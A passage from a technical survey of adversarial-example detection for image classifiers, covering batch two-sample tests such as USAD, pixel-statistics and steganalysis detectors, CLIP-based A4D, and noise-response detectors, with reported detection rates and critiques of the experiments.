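Cₓ = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄ₓ)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄ₓ)ᵀ,

where f̄ₓ is the average over the copies. The matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. PCD is the squared MMD between the matrices of the clean images and those of the batch. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to react less steadily because they tend to lie near a decision boundary and depend on fragile features, an idea that some single-image detectors also use.

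**Combining them** requires knowing how the two statistics vary when nothing is wrong. The defender repeatedly draws two separate groups of clean images, computes t = (VD, PCD) for each pair of groups, and estimates the 2×2 covariance matrix S of the results. The USAD statistic is

tᵀS⁻¹t.

If VD and PCD were uncorrelated, this would equal VD²/s₁² + PCD²/s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations on clean images. When they are correlated, the formula avoids counting the same evidence twice. A permutation test with S held fixed then gives the p-value.

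The weighting adds little power in some settings. Against PGD at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, power was 0.769 for VD alone, 0.752 for an equally weighted sum and 0.797 for USAD. In a similar experiment, adding MMD as a third statistic reduced power from 0.769 to 0.611.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays at or below α. They also prove that power approaches 1 as both groups grow, provided the attack changes the spread or the response to noise. An attack that changed only the average of the features could go undetected.

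In a toy problem with two input values, moving the batch closer to the decision boundary raised PCD but not VD. PCD might therefore work well for detecting optimised attacks, which stop close to the boundary. Closeness to the boundary is probably not the only reason PCD detects attacks, though, since it also has high power against bounded attacks with large budgets.

PCD is slow. A batch of 50 images needs 10,000 noisy copies, and one USAD test on ImageNet took 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for VD. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, halving the number of copies left PCD's power unchanged at about 0.5.

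### How many images the test needs

Zhou and colleagues set α to 5% and used 100 shuffles per test, so an alarm required that no more than four shuffled values reached the original one. They tested only adversarial images that had fooled the classifier, and they averaged each result over 1,000 repetitions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked by PGD at ε = 4/255, the power was:

| Images in the batch | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
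|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.832 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

MMD-DUAL combines MMD tests that use two different kernels. It closes much of the gap between SAMMD and USAD, so a comparison with SAMMD alone overstates the benefit of the new statistics.

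VD's perfect score also depends on the classifier. With 50 images and the same attack and budget, VD's power on a WideResNet-28 was only 0.321, while PCD reached 0.937 and USAD 0.959.

The reported standard deviations are usually below 0.03, but they do not capture all the uncertainty. For PGD at 4/255 on ResNet-18 with 50 images, SAMMD has a power of 0.832 in one of the paper's tables and 0.562 in another.

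### Batches that are mostly clean

A real batch is unlikely to be entirely adversarial. With the same attack and 50 images per batch, power fell as the share of clean images rose:

| Clean share of the batch | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| PCD | 0.996 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
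| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |

The last column is the false-positive rate. When the batch is 80% clean, it contains ten adversarial images, and VD alone does much better than USAD, probably because PCD has almost no power at that level and mainly adds noise to the combination. The best statistic therefore depends on the share of adversarial images, which the defender doesn't know.

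The mathematics explains why dilution does so much damage. Let η be the adversarial share of the batch and Δ the size of the difference that the test measures. Zhou and colleagues show that the probability of missing the attack shrinks roughly like

exp(−C · N · η² · Δ²), with N = nm/(n + m),

where C is a constant. If Δ stays about the same, halving the adversarial share means that the test needs four times as large an N.

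N cannot exceed the size of the reference set. With 100 reference images, N is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000. If the share of adversarial images in the batch of 50 fell from 10% to 5%, keeping the same power would require an N of about 133, which no batch size can provide with only 100 reference images. The defender would also need a larger reference set, for example 267 images with a batch of 267.

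The measurements fit this pattern. With 100 reference images and PGD at 8/255, USAD had these rates of alarm:

| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

This test therefore has little chance of detecting a single adversarial image among 50 clean ones, even when the image's perturbation is the full 8/255.

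### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet-1K, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen validation images and used batches of 50 adversarial images. Against a ResNet-50, the power was:

| Attack | SAMMD, 1/255 | SAMMD, 4/255 | USAD, 1/255 | USAD, 2/255 | USAD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.107 | 0.953 | 0.748 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.102 | 0.467 | 0.196 | 0.634 | 0.989 |
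| "CW" | 0.055 | 0.491 | 0.640 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.051 | 0.402 | 0.135 | 0.312 | 0.966 |
| PGD | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.217 | 0.813 | 0.994 |

At 8/255, SAMMD's power is at least 0.95 against every attack, so a comparison at that budget alone would hardly separate the methods. The differences appear at small budgets. USAD beats SAMMD throughout, but it misses most batches of BIM, FGSM and PGD images at 1/255. All the batches come from the same 500 photographs, so the 1,000 repetitions give little information about how the results would change with other photographs.

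Which attack is easier to detect depends on the classifier. At 1/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, USAD's power was 0.810 against FGSM and 0.298 against AutoAttack, whereas on ImageNet its power was higher against AutoAttack.

A vision transformer, ViT-B-16, made detection much easier. PCD and USAD reached a power of 1.000 against all five attacks at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255, while SAMMD started between 0.472 and 0.758 at 1/255. VD was less reliable, reaching 0.495 against PGD and 0.593 against BIM at 1/255, although the paper's text reports perfect detection for both. Against FGSM, VD's power rose from 0.533 at 1/255 to 0.811 at 3/255 and then fell to 0.643 at 8/255, so a larger perturbation can be harder for a given statistic to detect.

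### Attacks in other norms

The experiments with other norms used CIFAR-10. For ℓ2 attacks with budgets from 0.19 to 0.41, USAD and PCD detected nearly all batches of 50 images once the budget reached 0.25, and SAMMD was clearly weaker. These tests are demanding because the budgets are below 0.5, the ℓ2 budget Croce and Hein usually use on CIFAR-10.

VD and USAD also did well against sparse attacks, detecting nearly every batch when an ℓ0 attack had changed between 10 and 100 pixels. Against ℓ1 attacks with norms of 10, 20 and 30, VD's power was at least 0.977, while PCD's was 0.231, 0.476 and 0.719. The USAD experiments do not cover the much smaller ℓ1 budget of 4 that Shirian and colleagues used on CIFAR images.

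### Which attack "CW" refers to

The "CW" row in the ImageNet table almost certainly describes a bounded attack rather than an optimised one. Zhou and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's original paper, but they list CW among the ways to maximise a loss within a budget ε, and they ran it for five steps of size ε/5, like their other iterative attacks. The original attack has no ε and needs a much longer search, so these settings fit PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Gao and colleagues also list CW as a way to solve the bounded problem.

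The CW and PGD rows therefore use different losses but the same kind of attack, so USAD's power of 1.000 against "CW" at 4/255 is not evidence that it detects optimised perturbations.

The smallest budget in the experiment, 1/255, is still large compared with the perturbations that optimised attacks make. Changing every value by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 norm almost five times the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed for its easiest ImageNet targets. For most attacks, USAD's power fell sharply when the budget dropped from 2/255 to 1/255. Its power against optimised images could be lower still, unless their closeness to the decision boundary makes up for the smaller perturbation.

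### Attacks that take the test into account

Zhou and colleagues also built detector-aware attacks, which use PGD to maximise the classifier's loss minus the test statistic. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the power was:

| Statistic | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Detector-aware, 10 images | Detector-aware, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.614 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

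The attack in each row targets that row's own statistic. VD is easy to evade because the attacker only has to bring the spread of the features close to its normal value. An attack on USAD has to keep both the spread and the response to noise near normal, which explains how USAD can do better than either component.

The figure of 0.818 is probably too favourable to the test. The attack gives equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the test, without searching for a better balance, and the listed settings limit iterative attacks to five steps.

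One further experiment uses an attack that minimises distance, adding a term for evading the detector to the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner objective, with κ = 0 and 200 steps per image. On CIFAR-10, USAD detected 44.8% of the batches of 50 images and PCD detected 41.5%. PFD, a single-image detector, detected none of the images when the attack targeted it instead.

The drop from nearly 100% to 44.8% could be because the attack is optimised, because it is detector-aware, or both. An ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on the same images would separate the two effects, but the experiment does not include one. The perturbations have an average ℓ2 norm of only 0.072, about a third of a brightness step per value, so many of these attacks might fail once the values are rounded to whole steps.

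### What an alarm means

An alarm shows only that the batch differs from the reference set. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of a harmless difference using CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean pictures that closely resembles CIFAR-10. With α = 5%, PCD flagged 7.8% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%. With the threshold raised so that only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, both statistics still detected more than 99% of PGD batches at 4/255.

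This result is encouraging, but CIFAR-10.1 is a mild change, and PGD at 4/255 is easy for these statistics to detect. A new camera or a different mix of subjects could change the features much more. If the reference set covers all ten classes and a clean batch contains only cats, the batch's features will probably be less spread out, and VD may wrongly flag it. The defender therefore needs a reference set that matches normal traffic and must update it when the traffic changes.

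The test also does not identify which images in a batch are adversarial, a limit that Grosse and colleagues pointed out. Zhou and colleagues show how to split VD and PCD into a contribution from each image, so that a defender can inspect the largest contributors first. However, the guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole, and they did not test how often this ranking puts the adversarial images at the top.

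## Testing a single image by the statistics of its pixels

A batch test needs dozens of images, but many systems must judge one image at a time. The simplest single-image detectors examine only the image, so they work with any classifier and can run before it. They work only if the perturbation leaves a measurable trace in the pixels, so optimised attacks that change the pixels as little as possible are difficult to detect.

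### Estimating the noise

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so small irregular differences between them suggest noise. A wavelet transform isolates these differences. The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes a 2×2 block with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and computes

(a − b − c + d) / 2.

This is zero if the block is flat or if its brightness slopes evenly in any direction. If each pixel carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the results also have standard deviation σ.

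Edges and texture also produce large results, so a noise estimate based on an average would be too high. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the results from their median, is less sensitive to edges and texture. For Gaussian noise, dividing the MAD by 0.6745 gives the standard deviation σ.

Suppose a clean photograph has camera noise of 2 brightness steps. A perturbation that behaves like independent noise of 8 steps raises the total to √(2² + 8²) ≈ 8.2 steps, which is easy to detect. The average Carlini–Wagner perturbation for the easiest ImageNet targets has a root-mean-square size of 0.16 steps and raises the total to about 2.006. No threshold on the total noise can detect that increase, because the noise in clean photographs varies by far more from one to another.

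This estimate also depends on the perturbation's pattern. In Square Attack's vertical stripes and inside its patches, the four changes in a 2×2 block cancel in the formula, so a perturbation of the full 8/255 can have little effect on the estimate.

### Fourier spectra

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. For one colour channel X of N×N pixels, the coefficient of each wave is

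F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N), summed over all pixels (m, n).

The magnitude of F gives the wave's strength, and its phase gives the wave's position. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while a pattern of random signs has about the same energy at every frequency. A perturbation that is weak overall can therefore stand out at high frequencies, where the photograph has little energy.

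Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, trained a logistic regression on the magnitudes of clean and attacked images. They trained a separate detector for each attack and gave the bounded attacks a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. On CIFAR-10 they measured:

| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% |
| BIM | 97.8% |
| PGD | 97.9% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.1% |

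The phases did not help detect any of the attacks. Harder and colleagues attribute the weak results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner to both attacks minimising their perturbations. These two results are especially discouraging because each detector was tested on the same attack it was trained on.

### AutoAttack and image resolution

The popular benchmark RobustBench ranks defended classifiers, and its best-known ranking uses AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that this budget is unrealistically large because a simple detector would stop the attack. Their detector uses the same approach. It applies a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to the Fourier magnitudes, and it flagged every AutoAttack image on CIFAR-10.

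Lorenz and colleagues judge an attack by the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. This measure ignores false alarms, but their results also include the F1 score, from which the false-positive rate follows. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that flags a share R of the attacked ones has a false-positive rate of

2R/F1 − R − 1.

For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, R is 1 and F1 is 0.963, so the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of clean images. They also used ImageNet photographs shrunk to three sizes. Each cell below gives the share of attacked images flagged, followed by the share of clean images flagged, calculated in the same way:

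| Attack | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% / 21% | 100% / 16% | 100% / 15% |
| BIM | 87% / 35% | 97% / 33% | 99% / 17% |
| PGD | 88% / 36% | 96% / 36% | 97% / 17% |
| AutoAttack | 89% / 34% | 96% / 39% | 99% / 33% |
| DeepFool | 47% / 47% | 52% / 52% | 48% / 48% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52% / 52% | 54% / 54% | 59% / 59% |

A detector that rejects a third of all clean photographs has little practical use. The claim that AutoAttack is easy to detect therefore holds for this detector on CIFAR-10 but is too strong on ImageNet. When the detector also used the classifier's internal values, its false-positive rate for AutoAttack at 128×128 fell to about 3%.

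For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the detector flagged attacked and clean images equally often at every size. This would happen if the perturbations were so small that they almost never changed the detector's decision.

Lorenz and colleagues also conclude that low-resolution benchmarks are misleading, because bounded attacks become easier to detect as images get larger while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner do not. The table supports this, although resolution isn't the only influence. CIFAR-10 and the smallest ImageNet images have the same number of pixels, yet the false-positive rate for AutoAttack was 8% on one and 34% on the other. The largest images tested are also much smaller than the usual 224×224.

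They then reduced AutoAttack's budget. On the 64×64 pictures, the image-only detector gave these results:

| Budget | Attacks that fooled the classifier | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 96% | 39% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 1/255 | 99.95% | 45% | 46% |
| 0.5/255 | 98.4% | 45% | 48% |

At a budget of 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled this undefended classifier almost every time, and the detector did no better than guessing. Bounded attacks with a small enough budget can therefore be as hard to detect from the pixels as optimised ones.

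### Gradient energy

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* avoids training altogether. Its score compares brightness changes with overall brightness:

T(x) = (Gu)ᵀP(Gu) / Σ xᵢ²,

where u is the greyscale image with its border pixels repeated once, G computes brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, and P is a set of fixed weights. To get a false-positive rate of 5%, the defender sets the threshold at the score that 5% of clean images exceed.

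The evidence comes from a single photograph of peppers, attacked at 16/255. FGSM raised the score to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on how precisely G approximates the gradient, and PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same ℓ∞ norm left the score within 1% of its clean value. The wave's ℓ2 norm was about half that of FGSM, but a noisy pattern that small should still have raised the score by at least 75%. The comparison therefore shows that the score responds to fine detail.

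One image is not enough to measure an AUC or a false-positive rate. A clean photograph of gravel has much more gradient energy than one of the sky, and a useful threshold has to work for both. The experiment also allowed a large perturbation. A noisy pattern adds energy in proportion to the square of ε, so at ε = 8/255 the same patterns would raise the score to only about 1.8 to 2.0 times its clean value for FGSM and 1.2 to 1.3 times for PGD. The experiment did not include an optimised attack.

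### A4D: comparing an image with phrases about noise

Krakover and colleagues rely on a large pretrained model instead of a formula. Their method, A4D (Attack- and Architecture-Agnostic Adversarial Detector), uses CLIP, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that it can compare. It works as follows:

1. CLIP converts ten phrases, including "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering".
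2. The defender takes 200 clean images from the dataset and measures each one's similarity to each phrase.
3. The defender rescales the similarities so that each phrase has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the clean images.
4. Principal component analysis finds the direction v₁ along which the clean images' ten rescaled similarities vary most.
5. For a new image, the defender rescales its ten similarities in the same way, multiplies each by the matching entry of v₁ and adds the results. A high total suggests an attack.

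With only two phrases and v₁ = (0.71, 0.71), an image whose similarities are 2 and 1 standard deviations above average would score 0.71 × 2 + 0.71 × 1 ≈ 2.1.

Krakover and colleagues tested A4D on Tiny-ImageNet with four classifiers. FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, BIM and Square Attack had a budget of 8/255, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool used their original settings. The table compares A4D's AUCs with those of a wavelet noise estimate:

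| Classifier | Detector | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | Square | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | A4D | 99.64 | 99.67 | 99.75 | 99.44 | 93.61 | 78.03 | 77.55 |
| | Wavelet | 99.64 | 97.43 | 97.68 | 82.88 | 70.28 | 50.48 | 50.11 |
| ResNet34 | A4D | 94.70 | 98.01 | 96.79 | 96.27 | 95.57 | 86.27 | 85.64 |
| | Wavelet | 99.58 | 97.42 | 97.63 | 82.49 | 70.46 | 50.46 | 50.02 |
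| DeiT-Small | A4D | 99.24 | 98.16 | 98.39 | 97.76 | 97.84 | 77.31 | 78.62 |
| | Wavelet | 95.99 | 95.05 | 93.69 | 90.36 | 56.88 | 50.92 | 50.62 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | A4D | 93.80 | 95.38 | 97.87 | 83.18 | 98.24 | 62.83 | 63.47 |
| | Wavelet | 94.07 | 87.33 | 87.68 | 69.88 | 70.44 | 50.39 | 50.24 |

A detector based on MAD alone scored between 57% and 86% on the bounded attacks and about 50% on the two optimised ones. A4D is the only one of the three that does clearly better than chance on optimised attacks, but the wavelet estimate is better at finding FGSM on ResNet34 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the Mahalanobis detector, which uses the classifier's internal values, also had a higher average AUC than A4D (88.9% compared with 85.0%).

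If the clean and adversarial scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 78% would mean catching only about 29% of the adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 5%. ConvNeXt-Tiny's AUC of 63% would mean catching about 12%.

Krakover and colleagues call A4D "zero-shot" because it learns only from clean images, but they used attacked images to choose the phrases and the way of combining the similarities. The choice of phrases matters a lot, since "A noisy image" failed against every attack. The DeiT-Small results in the experiment that compared ways of combining similarities are identical to those in the main table. This suggests that they used the same images for tuning and testing, which would make the results somewhat too favourable.

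### Noise-like patterns or smaller perturbations?

Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of attack to the pattern of the perturbations. They argue that CLIP reacts to noise and that bounded perturbations look like noise, while those of Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool follow the edges in the picture. They checked this for only one classifier, DeiT-Small, by running an edge filter on 200 images and their perturbations and measuring how well the edges matched. The match was closer for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, the two attacks with the lowest AUCs.

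Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) also found that the patterns differ. In *Uncovering Distortion Differences*, they drew boxes around the main object in 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. Carlini–Wagner perturbations were mostly inside the box (96% in one picture of a horse). For PGD, on average only half of the largest changes were inside the box.

Wang and colleagues attribute this concentration to the Carlini–Wagner attack's starting from the original image and using the classifier's true gradients, which are usually largest on the object. When they started the attack from random noise, it left more changes in the background. The Boundary Attack also minimises the perturbation, but it starts from a different image and uses no gradients. Its changes were spread over the whole picture. The changes made by an optimised attack therefore don't have to follow the objects or edges in an image.

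A simpler explanation is that the optimised perturbations were smaller. Krakover and colleagues did not report or match the perturbations' norms. On a 64×64 image, a bound of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 3.5, and an optimised attack on an undefended classifier normally needs far less. They also found that attacked images move further from clean ones in CLIP's internal space as the allowed perturbation grows. The AutoAttack results at 1/255 show that a bounded attack can escape a pixel-based detector just by being small.

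Wang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network to tell three ℓ2 attacks apart. Its accuracy dropped once they added clean images as a fourth class, and they attributed this to the small difference between the attacked images and the originals.

Detection also depends on the pattern of the changes, as well as their size. On the Wide-ResNet, the wavelet estimate had an AUC of 99.6% for FGSM but only 70.3% for Square Attack. Both attacks change nearly every value by the full 8/255, so the pattern must account for most of this gap. A4D detected Square Attack well on all four classifiers even though the attack's flat patches do not look like noise, so A4D responds to more than noise-like texture.

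How far an attack goes past the decision boundary may also matter when a detector can use the classifier's internal values. Given those values, the random forest of Lorenz and colleagues flagged 94% of AutoAttack images made at 1/255 from 64×64 ImageNet pictures and 16% of clean ones, but it still could not detect DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner attacks.

Wavelet and Fourier detectors probably miss optimised attacks mainly because the perturbations are so small. It is still unclear whether size also explains A4D's results, because the experiment changed the norm along with the kind of attack. All the bounded attacks used ℓ∞, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool used ℓ2. Testing A4D on ℓ2 PGD images whose perturbations have the same ℓ2 size as the Carlini–Wagner ones would largely settle the question.

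### Steganalysis: looking for hidden messages

Steganography hides a message in a picture by slightly altering its pixels, and researchers in steganalysis had already developed ways to detect those alterations. Goodfellow and colleagues had described adversarial examples as a kind of "accidental steganography". In 2018, *Detecting Adversarial Examples* claimed to be the first work to detect them using established methods from image forensics or steganalysis. Bonnet and colleagues later described it as a proof of concept that used a basic detector and very small images.

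Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, applied two stronger sets of statistics to ImageNet. The simpler set, SPAM, uses differences between neighbouring pixels. Take a row from a smooth part of a photograph and change each value by one step:

| | Pixel values | Differences (left minus right) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 120, 120, 121, 121, 121 | 0, −1, 0, 0 |
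| Perturbed | 121, 119, 122, 122, 120 | 2, −3, 0, 2 |

The perturbed row has larger differences, and they occur in combinations that are rare in smooth areas. SPAM estimates the probability of each difference given the two before it:

P(Aⱼ₊₂ = x | Aⱼ₊₁ = y, Aⱼ = z), with x, y and z from −3 to 3.

That makes 7³ = 343 probabilities. SPAM averages them over the horizontal and vertical directions and separately over the diagonals, which gives 686 features.

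The larger set, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 different ways. The prediction errors, called residuals, contain little of the picture's content and are mostly noise. SRM rounds them to a few levels and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs, which gives 34,671 features. A classifier trained on clean and attacked images then learns which counts distinguish the two.

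These counts need large pictures. Suppose a perturbation raises the frequency of one combination from 1% to 1.2%. Among 50,000 groups of pixels, the expected count rises from 500 to 600, an increase of about 4.5 times the standard deviation of 22 if the groups are independent. Among 1,000 groups, roughly what a CIFAR-10 picture provides, it rises from 10 to 12, which is well within normal variation. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason their method does not perform very well on CIFAR-10.

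They attacked 40,000 ImageNet images using VGG-16 and kept 10,000 for testing. The table gives the average of the accuracies on clean and attacked images, so 50% is chance:

| Attack | SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 97.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| BIM, 2/255 | 94.1% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| BIM, 8/255 | 96.0% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| DeepFool | 85.2% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
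| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 68.7% | 89.5% | 92.9% |

The extra features made little difference against bounded attacks but raised accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack by about 21 percentage points. The enhanced version gives more weight to pixels that an attack would probably change. It estimates which pixels these are by using the classifier's gradients or running the expected attack, so it no longer relies on the image alone.

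These results are far better than those of the Fourier detectors, but Liu and colleagues tested each detector on the same attack they had trained it on. They suggest a defender could run a series of detectors, one for each common attack. The false alarms would add up. SRM alone wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean images when trained on DeepFool and 11.9% when trained on Carlini–Wagner.

Bonnet and colleagues set a harder test on 224×224 ImageNet images with whole-number pixel values. They trained their detectors only on FGSM images and then tried them on other attacks. Besides SRM and the neural network SRNet, they used SCRMQ1, a colour version of SRM with 18,157 features. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the two feature-based detectors flagged:

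| Attack | Average ℓ2 norm | SRM | SCRMQ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.12 | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| PGD (ℓ2) | 0.33 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.38 | 68.8% | 83.6% |
| DDN | 0.73 | 79.5% | 91.9% |

SCRMQ1 did better than SRM with about half as many features, probably because SRM used only the brightness of each pixel and not the relations between its colours. SRNet did better than both, at 93% to 95%.

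Some of these perturbations are very sparse. In an image stored as whole numbers, a perturbation with a norm of 0.38, or 97 brightness steps, can alter at most 97² = 9,409 of the 150,528 values, or about 6%. Optimised perturbations leave traces in the pixels, but a single noise estimate is too crude to find them.

The comparison between PGD and Carlini–Wagner also supports the explanation based on perturbation size. Their perturbations had similar average norms, and each of the three detectors flagged the two attacks at rates within four percentage points of each other. The comparison is not a complete test, because Bonnet and colleagues ran PGD as an optimised attack.

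SRM did much worse here than in the work of Liu and colleagues. Bonnet and colleagues suggest rounding and finer attacks as reasons, and training on a different attack probably also contributed.

Steganography can also help attackers. When Bonnet and colleagues used steganographic methods to choose which pixels to change, SRNet's detection rate for PGD fell from 93% to 21%, although the perturbations became larger. Their related paper, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, also concludes that this is an effective way to avoid detection.

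Later work moved further towards neural networks. The review *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (2023) cites ADNet, a 2022 network that combines steganalysis with an attention mechanism, and another 2022 detector designed to withstand attackers who know about it. Krakover and colleagues did not compare A4D with any steganalysis detector. Unlike A4D, such detectors need attacked images for training, so a comparison on the same images would show how much detection a defender gives up by avoiding that training.

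## Testing a single image by disturbing it and watching the prediction

Some detectors use the classifier under attack, which pixel detectors do not. They change the suspect image slightly, run the classifier again and measure how much its output changes. An optimised attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a small disturbance may push the image back across it. A bounded attack can leave the image far past the boundary, where the same disturbance may not change the output.

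On the example classifier, random noise of 8/255 per value moves the margin by about 1.7 (one standard deviation), which gives these results:

| Image | ℓ2 norm of the perturbation | Margin | Chance that noise changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 50 | almost 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.91 | just below 0 | about 50% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 5 | 1.0 | −5 | 0.2% |
| Sign step of 4/255 | 6.1 | −207 | almost 0 |

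A detector based on label changes would therefore catch only the smallest perturbation. It would also flag any clean image with a margin near zero, such as a photograph for which the classifier gives two labels almost equal scores.

Real networks only partly follow this pattern. The detectors described here date from 2017 to 2023, and their ImageNet tests used convolutional networks, so the detection rates may not hold for current classifiers.

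### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi introduced this approach in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). The idea is that a simplified copy of a clean image should get nearly the same prediction as the original. The detector works as follows:

1. Classify the image and keep the probabilities of all the classes.
2. Make simplified copies. One has fewer colour levels, one has each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbourhood, and one averages patches that look alike.
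3. Classify the copies.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the original probabilities and those of each copy, and raise the alarm if the largest sum exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an optimised attack on the dog photograph makes the classifier give "wolf" 52%, "dog" 47% and "cat" 1%. After smoothing, it gives "dog" 80%, "wolf" 19% and "cat" 1%. The absolute differences add up to 0.66, out of a maximum of 2. If a bounded attack had given "wolf" 99.9% and smoothing lowered this only to 98%, the sum would be about 0.04.

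A simpler version compares only the labels, so it can miss a large shift in probability that leaves the label unchanged. *ShuffleDetect* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2023) describes one such detector, adaptive noise reduction, which also reduces the number of levels and smooths the image.

Reducing the number of colour levels preserves a small perturbation's average effect over many values and adds rounding error. With 32 levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are about 8 brightness steps apart. A change of one step therefore moves only about one value in eight to a different level, but that value changes by 8 steps. On the example classifier, the rounding error moves the margin by about 0.5 if the errors are unrelated to the weights. That is enough to undo an attack that stops right at the boundary, but not one that goes a little further.

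Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, quote detection rates from the feature squeezing paper. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 100% of ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner images but only 55% of ℓ∞ PGD images, while flagging fewer than 5% of clean images. On ImageNet, with MobileNet, a small network, it detected 64% of ℓ∞ PGD images while flagging 5% of clean images. Xu and colleagues suspected that squeezing is better suited to small perturbations, which agrees with the example classifier.

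The low detection rate for bounded attacks may not be general, since Chitic and colleagues reran feature squeezing on ten ImageNet networks and measured a rate of 94.7% against untargeted BIM.

### The direction in which noise moves the scores

Roth and colleagues add random noise too, but they don't wait for the label to change. They check whether the noise consistently favours one particular other class. Let y be the predicted class, z another class and f the scores. For noise η, they compute

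g = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)],

which is positive if the noise helps z relative to y. They average g over many noise samples. They then subtract the mean of g for clean images of class y and divide by its standard deviation. Each pair of classes has its own mean, standard deviation and threshold. The detector raises the alarm if the standardised value exceeds the threshold for any z, and the z with the largest excess is its guess at the correct label.

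Suppose an attack has turned the dog into a "wolf". On clean wolf photographs, noise raises the score of "dog" relative to "wolf" by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the suspect image the average rise is 2.2, so the standardised value is (2.2 − 0.2)/0.5 = 4. This exceeds the threshold of 3, so the detector flags the image and gives "dog" as the likely original class.

This test would fail on the example classifier because, in a linear model, the average effect of noise on the margin is zero for every image, clean or adversarial. The method therefore depends on how a real network's scores curve around an adversarial image.

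Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images sit in narrow, cone-shaped regions of the wrong class. The attack finds one special direction, but moving away from the adversarial image in most random directions raises the probability of the original class. That probability rises faster than those of wrong classes other than the predicted one, but on average it never becomes the highest. Checking only whether noise changes the label would therefore miss many of the images that this test finds.

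They tested five ImageNet networks against ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 2/255 and 20 iterations. They chose this budget because it was the smallest that fooled the networks on almost every image.

| Network | Clean images flagged | PGD images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG-11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
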